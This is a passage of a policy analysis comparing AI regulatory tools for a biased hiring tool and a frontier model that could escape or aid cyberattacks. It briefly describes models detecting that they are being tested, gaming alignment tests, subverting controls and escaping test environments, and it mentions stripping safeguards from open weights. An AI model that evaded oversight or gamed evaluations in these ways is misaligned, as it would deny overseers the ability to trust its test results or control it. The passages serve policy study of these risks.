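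A bias test measures an average difference over thousands of decisions, so one odd ranking proves little. Rare successes matter more in a cyber test, which measures the most the model can do. If a model breaks into the practice network only once in 100 attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting in at least once.

Outside testing of frontier models has focused on the second kind of measurement. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists the areas in which outsiders assessed GPT-5, including long autonomous tasks, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity. A vendor could not learn from those results whether the model favours male applicants.

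Passing a test for dangerous abilities is also weaker evidence than failing one. Bengio and colleagues note that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule it out, since the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. They conclude that decisions that rely on these tests need large safety margins.

The phrase "before release" creates a further difficulty, because a law that set a single testing date at the model's release could miss the problems in both cases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and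 that models may detect that they are being tested. Case B therefore calls for tests during training, and case A for tests after a vendor has adapted the model, which usually happens after its release.

The same laboratory could run tests for present harms and catastrophic risks under the same rules on secure access and record-keeping. A developer that found bias in its general-purpose model could warn every vendor that builds on it.

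### Licensing

Arbel and colleagues briefly sketch a licensing regime in which a firm would need a regulator's approval before developing a new AI system or using AI in a new context. Depending on the system, the firm might have to justify its plans on grounds such as safety, nondiscrimination, accuracy, transparency, accountability and resilience in a disaster. The regulator could make firms keep important systems up to date, and could allow valuable, low-risk uses while refusing dangerous ones.

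The vendor would apply in case A, because it was using a general-purpose model for hiring, while the developer would apply in case B, before training. The safety and nondiscrimination parts of the application would therefore often come from different firms, perhaps years apart. One application would cover both mainly when the firm that trains a model also sells it for a sensitive use. Even then, each part needs its own pass mark, because if officials added the scores together, a good result on discrimination could make up for a bad one on cyberattacks.

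Bengio and colleagues propose narrower licensing. They want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, while sparing small, predictable models from bureaucratic hurdles. The hiring tool would probably not need such a licence.

They also propose that frontier developers submit **safety cases**, which are structured arguments that a system will stay within acceptable limits. These arguments are made of claims that evidence could prove false. The developer carries the burden of proof and is liable if its claims turn out to be false. This format would work in both of the cases here, though each would need its own evidence. A vendor could claim that its tool shortlists equally qualified men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other. A frontier developer could claim that its model can't leave the test environment even when testers help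 it.

Licensing has drawbacks for both aims. A large company can afford a long application more easily than a small one can, so a broad licence may protect the firms that already dominate the market. Customers may also take a licence as a guarantee of qualities that the regulator never examined.

### Outside audit

An outside auditor checks a company's claims against evidence the company holds. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to make frontier developers give auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development, including access to the model's internal workings and permission to train it further. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a broadly similar voluntary arrangement, with embedded evaluators who work inside the company.

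#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

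Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and information on model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted contents.

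These terms improve on earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from an internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, a qualification that a company might prefer to keep out of a published review.

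#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work is narrower and mostly short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

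Under the publication terms that Mowshowitz also quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the gap limits its conclusions, which would tell readers that information is missing, though perhaps not what it is.

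Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

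#### What the audits can establish

OpenAI is right about the lack of standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that there are no standards for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to pay for the work. An evaluator that relies on income from the company it evaluates has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

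The science of evaluating models is also unsettled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no established methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, says that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that evaluators may misjudge a system if they test the model without the software around it.

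All of this concerns case B. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they would not reveal a biased hiring tool. A bias auditor would have to get applicants' records, the ranking criteria and the results from the vendor and the employer. That auditor could borrow several of the publication rules, such as the ban on vetoes and the right to comment on redactions, but the categories of redaction need more care. Anthropic can remove customer data from a report on loss of control without weakening the argument much. In a report on hiring, data about the customer's applicants may be most of the evidence, so the auditor would need a right to publish group totals.

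### Human oversight

The Center for AI Safety expects human oversight to reduce bias and to help people detect and disable hazardous systems before they cause harm. It quotes the EU proposal, which says a person should be able to "override a decision". Correcting a biased decision and disabling a hazardous system involve different people, different decisions and different amounts of available time.

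In case A, the employer would let a recruiter overrule the tool. If 5,000 people apply and the recruiter spends three minutes on each application, the review takes 250 hours, so the employer will be tempted to show her only the top 100. She would then see none of the women whom the tool had pushed below that cutoff. A useful requirement would have her read a random sample of rejected applications and let her suspend the tool, but the sample might still be too small to reveal a modest bias.

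In case B, someone at the developer must watch the model during training and internal use, and must be able to cut off its computing power and network access. These measures may protect against loss of control if the monitoring system raises an alarm before the damage occurs. They do much less to prevent misuse, because the human in charge of the model is the attacker, and a criminal group could fully comply with a rule that every AI agent must have a human supervisor.

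Competition puts pressure on oversight in both cases. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies, governments and militaries may have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to rivals that do. A legal minimum helps because it binds the rivals too. The cases can also share requirements for logs and for a named person with the authority to stop a system, but they need separate alarms, skills and controls.

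### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Bengio and colleagues want regulators to mandate incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. An incident-reporting duty requires a company to tell an authority when something goes wrong, so that the authority can warn others. This duty suits case B well because a model's escape from a test environment is an event with a specific date, and a quick report could let other developers check their own systems. The authority may have to keep technical details confidential until someone fixes the flaw.

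Case A may never produce an event to report, because the harm appears only in the totals. A duty to report "incidents" would miss it unless the law also set a statistical trigger, such as a gap in shortlisting rates above a stated size, and required the employer or vendor to calculate the rates regularly. With such a trigger, one reporting office could serve both cases.

The same system should also cover near misses. The reversed reward at OpenAI produced only obscene text, but Arbel and colleagues think people should treat it as a major accident. The same mistake in a more capable system could do far more damage.

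Whistleblower protection passes the two-case test most clearly, although it isn't on the Center's list. It forbids employers to punish people who report a danger and gives those people a safe channel to a regulator. The same ban on retaliation would protect an engineer at the vendor who reports that managers hid poor results from a bias test and a researcher at the developer who reports that managers ignored an escape. It would also help when an embedded evaluator isn't allowed to publish something an employee told them, because the employee could take it directly to the regulator.

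Whistleblower protection has two limits. It no longer covers both kinds of harm if legislators protect only reports about catastrophic risk, which would leave the vendor's engineer unprotected. And employees can't report a problem that nobody in the company knows about, which may be the case with a bias that no one has measured.

### Liability

Liability comes closest to the Center for AI Safety's description. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, whatever the harm is. Arbel and colleagues say this can lead developers to test their systems, improve data security and learn how their products work, which they might otherwise skip in a hurry to sell. In case A, the women could sue for discrimination. In case B, the grid's customers could sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care.

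But liability deters less when the defendant expects to pay less than the full cost of the harm. In case A, this usually happens because victims don't sue. If the tool costs each of 1,000 women $20,000, the total harm is $20 million. If only one woman in 20 discovers the bias and wins, the defendants pay $1 million. Arbel and colleagues cite this difficulty of tracing AI harms to a wrongdoer, along with overworked courts and slow enforcement, as reasons not to rely on penalties after the event.

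In case B, the damage may exceed everything the defendant owns. Suppose a court orders a small developer to pay $500 million, and the developer goes bankrupt with assets worth $30 million. The victims would usually share whatever remained after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy were paid, so they would receive at most 6% of the award.

For society, a safeguard is worth buying if it costs less than the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the damage. A company that considers only its own money would make the same calculation, but count the damage only up to the value of its assets. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. Society should be willing to pay up to $10 million for it, while such a company with $30 million in assets would pay up to $300,000.

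A very large developer could pay for a $1 billion disaster, but no company could pay for a $1 trillion one, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Liability therefore deters the largest harms least, even if the law holds the right company responsible. Compulsory insurance would help with mid-sized disasters, because insurers would charge careless developers more. A regulator has to act before the worst harms occur, so Bengio and colleagues pair liability with evaluations and safety cases.

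### Requirements that serve one aim or conflict

Some good rules reduce only one kind of harm. Arbel and colleagues consider voice cloning and fake-video services good candidates for regulation or prohibition, because people can easily use them for fraud and harassment. A ban on voice cloning would prevent some scams but would not affect the model in case B. Arbel and colleagues also want precautionary limits, or bans, on AI that recursively improves itself. Such limits might prevent a loss of control, but they would not stop the hiring tool from ranking women below men.

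Other rules reduce one kind of harm but increase another. To catch the criminal group in case B, a developer may have to check customers' identities, store their conversations and look for suspicious patterns across accounts. Those conversations may contain medical questions, business secrets and, in case A, the details of job applicants. Loss of privacy is a present harm, but monitoring can also reduce present harms by catching fraudsters, so the conflict is not simply between present and future harms.

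The conflict is worse when offences are rare. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning a serious attack, and that a detector flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Many of the innocent people would be security staff, who ask the same questions as attackers. A law can limit the damage by requiring automated screening before any human reads a conversation, limiting storage to short periods and banning other uses of the data. It can't remove the conflict, because shorter storage also makes a slow attack harder to detect.

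Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back. Arbel and colleagues note that users have trained published models on racist and toxic material and built others to write malware or spam. They favour caution and possible limits on publication, but accept that smaller, vetted models can help individuals and small groups experiment and work on alignment.

Keeping the weights private makes it harder for an attacker to strip out the safeguards in case B, but it may also make bias harder to find and correct in case A. Solaiman points out that reproducing a test may require access to the weights, so an academic who doubted the developer's results might be unable to check them. A small vendor would also have fewer models to build on and less bargaining power when it asked a developer to fix a fault. Giving vetted researchers access on secure computers would restore some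 scrutiny but would not help competition. Restriction is therefore easiest to justify for models with demonstrated dangerous abilities, and hard to justify for small models that add little to what an attacker can already get.

### The requirements compared

| Requirement | Serves | Where the overlap ends |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Both | Someone inside must know of the danger, and the law must protect reports of either harm |
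| Liability | Both | Few victims sue in case A; damage may exceed the defendant's assets in case B |
| Outside audit | Both | Auditors can share access and publication rules, but not measurements |
| Incident reporting | Both | Case A needs a statistical trigger; case B needs fast reports of single events |
| Licensing | Both | Applicants often differ, and each ground needs its own pass mark |
| Testing before release | Both, through separate tests | Laboratories can share staff and security, but the tests differ in timing and method |
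| Human oversight | Both, through separate duties | A recruiter reviews rejections; a developer's staff must be able to stop a model |
| Training-data duties | Mainly present harm | The two cases share records of sources; reward errors need a review of training runs |
| Ban on voice-cloning services | Present harm only | No effect on case B |
| Limits on self-improving AI | Catastrophic risk only | No effect on case A |
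| Monitoring of users | Catastrophic risk and fraud, at the expense of privacy | Most people whom a detector flags may be innocent |
| Restrictions on open weights | Catastrophic risk, at the expense of scrutiny and competition | Secure access for researchers restores some scrutiny but no competition |

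## Dividing duties among suppliers, developers and deployers

Most of these requirements could apply to several organisations. For instance, a duty to test for bias might fall on the developer of a general-purpose model, the vendor that turns the model into a hiring tool, the employer that uses the tool, or all of them.

### The least-cost rule

A long-standing principle of accident law places responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend it as a starting point for AI. Suppose a fault in a general-purpose model makes hiring tools underrate women. The developer could fix the model once for $2 million, or each vendor could correct its own tool for $20,000. If 500 vendors use the model, correcting every tool would cost $10 million, so the developer should act. If only three do, it would cost $60,000,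 so the vendors should act.

Regulators rarely have such figures, and the firms that do have them can exaggerate them. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a patient who relies on a chatbot's false medical advice. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the advice, and the patient could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these precautions would have been cheapest.

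The knowledge needed to prevent a harm is also divided among several actors. The developer knows the model, the deployer knows how it is used, and the cloud supplier sees the computing activity. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users understand their own purposes best but may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in the supply chain.

This is why several actors often have duties under the rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law for the point that, when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to do too little to prevent it. In case A, the vendor's tests can find bias that the tool learned from old records, but only the employer can notice that its criteria exclude good candidates. Holding only one of them responsible would leave one of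 these faults unaddressed.

For deliberate attacks, the rule should be amended to place the duty on the cheapest avoider that the law can reach, which is often a company further up the chain. The criminal group in case B could prevent the attack by not launching it, and Curl and Rozenshtein say that the rule may point to the user in cases of intentional misuse. But the group may be anonymous or abroad, and a duty is not useful if the law can't reach whoever bears it.

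Curl and Rozenshtein observe that upstream rules are blunter, because suppliers can restrict a capability but know little about how it is used. Downstream rules can be more precise, but someone must monitor each use, and small deployers may lack the money or motive to do so.

### Case A along the chain

| Actor | What it can see | What it can change | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud supplier | Who rents its machines and how much they use | Access to the machines | Nothing useful about bias |
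| Model developer | The model's training data and its results in general tests | The model, for every customer at once | Known biases and limits, and notice of new versions |
| Vendor | The old hiring decisions and the finished tool's rankings in tests | The extra training and the details that the tool takes into account | Test results, suitable uses and instructions for checking rejections |
| Employer | Real applications, its own criteria and who gets an interview | The criteria, the cutoff and whether to use the tool | An explanation to applicants, and shortlisting rates to the vendor |

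It is reasonable for the cloud supplier to have no duty here, because it could stop the bias only by shutting down the vendor and has no way of knowing that it should.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026 and replaces the state's 2024 AI Act from January 2027. It requires companies to pass much of this information down the supply chain. The developer of a hiring tool must describe its intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The developer must also give employers instructions for monitoring and human review, and tell them about material updates. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the tool materially influenced a rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days of the rejection, along with how to request more information, including the developer's name and the version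 number.

The Act leaves two gaps in the information the vendor receives. Employers don't have to send shortlisting rates back to the vendor, so it may never learn how its tool performs on real applicants. A component's supplier counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to be part of such a tool, or did something similar, so a company that sells a general-purpose model for any lawful purpose could be excluded. The vendor must describe the training data only "to the extent known", and it may know very little about the data behind another company's model.

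### Case B along the chain

| Actor | What it can see | What it can change | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud supplier | The customer's identity, and the size and timing of computing jobs | Access, immediately | Reports of suspicious customers and very large jobs to the authorities |
| Frontier developer | Training, tests, internal use and customers' requests | Training, safeguards, the model's network access and customers' accounts | Weaknesses in the safeguards to product makers; escapes and attacks to the authorities |
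| Maker of a coding assistant | The tools and networks that its product can reach, and users' tasks | The product's permissions and users' accounts | Signs of misuse to the developer |
| Grid operator | Its own network and attacks on it | Patches, separation of control systems and manual restart | Details of attacks to the authorities and other operators |

The cloud supplier matters much more in this case. It already meters usage, so reporting large jobs would add little work. However, the law would have to define "large", and the reports wouldn't show what the computing was for. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that close monitoring could expose trade secrets, and that officials could abuse a power to cut companies off from computing.

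The developer can see and control more than the other parties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers can limit some risks, such as the production of prohibited content, more reliably in the model itself than by asking every company that builds on it to add overlapping safeguards. The maker of the coding assistant still has duties of its own, because only it knows whether its product can open a terminal or log in to a customer's server.

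If the model escapes from the developer's own test environment, no product maker is involved. Only the developer and the cloud supplier can intervene early, and when the developer owns its data centres, they are the same company. A duty to notify an outside authority is most valuable in that case, because there is no independent supplier to notice the escape.

The grid operator may not use AI at all, so a law that binds only developers and deployers would not cover it. Yet the operator may be able to prevent part of the harm more cheaply than anyone else, since it can separate its control systems from the internet whichever model the attacker uses.

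### How a weak standard can lower safety

Firms also respond to each other's duties. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study a regulator, a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" that adapts it. In case A, these are the model's developer and the vendor. The technology has two measurable qualities, performance (α) and safety (β), and the game runs as follows:

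1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist (θ<sub>G</sub>), the specialist (θ<sub>D</sub>), both or neither.
2. The two firms bargain over the revenue. The generalist will get a share δ and the specialist the rest, 1 − δ.
3. The generalist brings the technology to performance α₀ and safety β₀, or withdraws.
4. The specialist brings it to performance α₁ and safety β₁, or withdraws.
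5. The firms sell the product and share the revenue. If either has withdrawn, both get nothing.

The simplest version leaves out performance. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and the cost of safety work rises with its square:

Generalist's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. If the specialist stays in the game, its best choice is

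β₁ = max[θ<sub>D</sub>, β₀ + (1 − δ)r/(2c₁)].

It adds a fixed amount to the safety it receives, unless the standard requires more. Without regulation, the generalist's best choice is β₀ = δr/(2c₀).

Laufer and colleagues set r, c₀ and c₁ to 1. If the firms also split the revenue equally, then without regulation the generalist provides 0.25 units of safety and the specialist adds another 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm's profit is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

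Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist alone to reach a safety level of 0.4. If the generalist does no safety work, the specialist has to supply all 0.4 units at a cost of 0.4² = 0.16. Its share of the revenue is 0.2, so it still makes 0.04 and stays in business. The generalist also collects 0.2 but has no costs, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. The generalist therefore stops investing in safety, and the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

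| Minimum standard | Generalist's safety level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The top and bottom rows are Laufer and colleagues' example, and the other rows follow from their formulas with the revenue share fixed at one half. With these numbers, a standard for the specialist lowers safety only if it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by investing as before. At 0.5 or above, the standard is no lower than the safety the firms would have reached anyway. A strict standard of 1 for the specialist alone achieves high safety, but the generalist invests just enough to keep the specialist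 from withdrawing, and the specialist makes no profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak safety standard will make the product less safe. The drop can be small: when the firms bargain over the split to maximise their joint profit, a standard of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49. The standard has a larger effect on how revenue is divided, with the generalist getting about 88% and the specialist again making no profit.

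The bottom row shows why firms might welcome regulation that covers them both. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue it brings in, so both do too little. Each would gain if both did more, but the specialist moves last and would profit from breaking a promise to do so. Standards of 0.5 and 1, the levels that a single company doing both jobs would choose, remove that temptation.

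Laufer and colleagues then put performance back into the model and simulate 49,686 games, in which both the backfiring and the shared gains recur. In some versions, a firm pays extra to work on both performance and safety. If the regulator binds only the specialist in those versions, the generalist improves only performance and leaves safety to the specialist.

#### The assumptions behind the result

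A weak standard backfires only if buyers pay more for a safer product. Otherwise, neither firm would do any voluntary safety work for the standard to displace. In case A, the buyer is an employer and the victims are applicants, so there may be little voluntary work to displace. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and a single measure of safety.

Another assumption is that the specialist can make up for anything the generalist leaves out. A vendor may be able to correct some bias in a model it rents, but it can't prevent an escape that happened in the developer's laboratory months earlier. The analysis is therefore more useful for bias than for escapes.

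The result also depends on how the firms share revenue. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that serves several competing firms and finds that a minimum standard on either side never reduces total investment in safety. In Tsoy's game, the provider does its safety work first and negotiates fees afterwards, so it can charge more for a model that spares its customers accidents or extra training. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms fix the revenue split before anyone invests. That difference probably explains part of the disagreement, although Tsoy attributes the disagreement more broadly to how the earlier model treats costs, competition and bargaining.

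Neither model has been tested against real firms, and Tsoy's explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. But in both, the upstream company may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full value of that work. A legislator who can't tell which model is closer to reality therefore has a reason to regulate both firms. Overly strict rules are still a danger, because in Tsoy's model they can slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

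### Contracts that move responsibility downstream

A developer can use a contract to undo a careful division of duties. It might supply its model without a warranty, cap its liability and make the vendor pay for claims. The vendor can then impose similar terms on the employer, which ends up paying for faults in data it has never seen. The rejected women didn't sign these contracts, but the terms affect which company pays for the harm and so has a reason to prevent it.

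Such terms can be sensible. A vendor that can prevent a fault more cheaply than the developer may accept the risk in return for a lower price. That works only if the vendor understands the risk and has enough bargaining power to refuse the terms.

The AI Now Institute objected to these disclaimers in a 2023 policy brief on general-purpose AI. It argued that a standard legal disclaimer should not release the original developer from responsibility, because downstream companies lack the resources, access and ability to deal with all the risks. *Regulating AI Agents* cites evidence that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users who have little practical control.

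#### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would limit these contracts. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. The bill would let victims sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty. It would also make the developer strictly liable for a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, even if the developer had taken every care.

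A deployer that substantially modified the system, or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it, would be liable as if it were the developer. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, though it could then try to recover the money. This would give deployers a reason to buy from developers that can pay. If the developer was in court and solvent, and the deployer had neither modified nor misused the system, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request.

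The bill would make a term in a contract between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if it waived a right, ruled out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limited liability for harm from the system. The same would apply to terms that consumers accept. The word "unreasonably" would allow some liability caps, and judges would have to decide how low a cap could be.

In case A, the vendor would count as the developer of its hiring tool, and the women could sue the vendor for their financial losses. If the employer had carelessly chosen criteria that excluded women, the bill would not make it liable as long as the vendor could pay, because the employer would have neither modified the tool nor intentionally misused it. Discrimination law would still apply, but the bill alone gives the employer too little reason to be careful.

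Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* notes that the bill would also cover harm that occurred before its enactment, which raises questions of fairness. Retroactive liability may compensate victims, but it can't make past conduct safer.

Colorado's new Act takes a more balanced approach to discrimination, dividing liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The Act also voids most contract terms under which one company would pay for the other's discrimination. Colorado has at least begun to allocate liability across the layers of an AI system for decisions about jobs, loans and housing, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims that no jurisdiction has yet done so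 deliberately.

### Audits of the company, the model and the application

Auditors face the same problem of scattered knowledge. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett et al., 2023) proposes audits at three levels that inform each other. A governance audit examines the company that designs the model, including its procedures and lines of responsibility. A model audit tests the model after initial training and before release. An application audit examines a product that uses the model, including its purpose and effects over time.

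In case A, the governance auditor could tell the model auditor where the training data came from, which known faults the company decided to accept, and who approved that decision. The model auditor could then test for those faults and give the application auditor a list of the model's limits. If the model tended to favour confident writing, for example, the application auditor would check whether the hiring tool marked down women who described their achievements more modestly. The application auditor should report any bad result to the model auditor, who can then look for the same fault in other products.

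In case B, the governance auditor would ask who can disconnect a model during training and whether that person has practised it. The model auditor would measure the model's ability to attack networks, and the application auditor would check what a coding assistant can access. To catch an escape during development, the governance audit would have to cover internal use, and the model auditor would have to start earlier than Mökander and colleagues propose.

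This arrangement works only if the auditors are allowed to share their findings. A confidentiality clause between the developer and its auditor could mean that the vendor's auditor gets a certificate but no list of limits. The law could require a short technical summary for downstream auditors, even when the full report stays confidential.

### After modification or open release

Responsibility becomes harder to assign once somebody changes the model. Usually, a company that makes a major change takes on the original developer's duties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act applies this rule to substantial modifications of high-risk systems, and that the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective software and components. Colorado releases an earlier developer if an unaffiliated company changes the tool's intended use.

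These rules follow the least-cost principle when the modifier is a known company that understands what it changed. They work badly when the modifier is an anonymous attacker, which is much more likely once a model's weights are public. A developer that keeps its weights private can close an account, fix the model for everyone or withdraw it. A developer that has released the weights can still publish a warning and a better version, but it cannot recall the copies or make anyone update them.

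Under the US Senate bill, a developer would escape strict liability for harm that a substantial modification alone had caused. But a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Anyone who publishes a model's weights expects people to alter them, and the MIT researchers removed a Meta model's safeguards for only about $200. A court could decide that the developer should have anticipated such a change, even if the licence forbade it. Curl and Rozenshtein raise the opposite concern, that it may be unfair to blame the creators of an open model for one failure among hundreds of applications.

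In case A, open weights justify heavier duties for the vendor. The vendor can inspect the model, retrain it more deeply and keep a tested version for as long as it likes, so it has less excuse for passing on a bias. It also has to watch for the developer's corrections, because nobody else will install them.

In case B, the developer's most important duty is to test the model before publishing it. The developer should remove the safeguards from a copy, train that copy further for an attack, and test the result, since a capable criminal would use that version. If the altered copy is too dangerous, the developer should keep the weights private. After publication, websites that host the model can take down copies, and cloud suppliers can refuse to run it for suspicious customers, but neither can stop an attacker who has saved a copy and owns enough computers to run it. Much of the remaining protection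 then depends on the grid operator.

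## Setting the thresholds at which duties apply

A duty to test a model for cyberattack skills makes sense for the developer in case B, but not for a student who trains a small model on a laptop. Legislators separate the two with a threshold, a criterion that decides whether a duty applies. They mostly use four kinds, based on the amount of computing that went into a model, the size of the company behind it, how people use it, or the abilities it shows in tests.

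### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that chips carry out while a developer trains a model. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the figure. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. On the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 chips would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and nearly eight months to perform 10²⁶. For many language models, there is also a shortcut:

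Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would reach 10²⁵ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The European Commission estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature, companies that reach 10²⁶ operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

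The main legal thresholds appear in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, AGORA's copy of SB 53, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Jurisdiction | Compute figure | Legal source | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ | AI Act, Article 51(2) | None, but the developer can contest the result |
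| California | More than 10²⁶ | SB 53, section 22757.11 | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ | AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree | State-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights |
| United States (draft only) | More than 10²⁶ | Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft | Annual revenue above $50 million |

In the EU, a model above the training-compute threshold is presumed to carry systemic risk. Its developer can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but must supply the evidence and keep complying while the Commission decides. The Commission also uses a much lower threshold, 10²³ floating-point operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it generates language or makes images or video from text.

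A major advantage of a compute test is that developers can usually tell before training whether they will cross the threshold, because they have to reserve chips in advance. EU law requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that they will.

But developers calculate their own models' training compute. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ operations could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. Outsiders can seldom check these figures. When a company publishes too little information, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a range with California's threshold in the middle.

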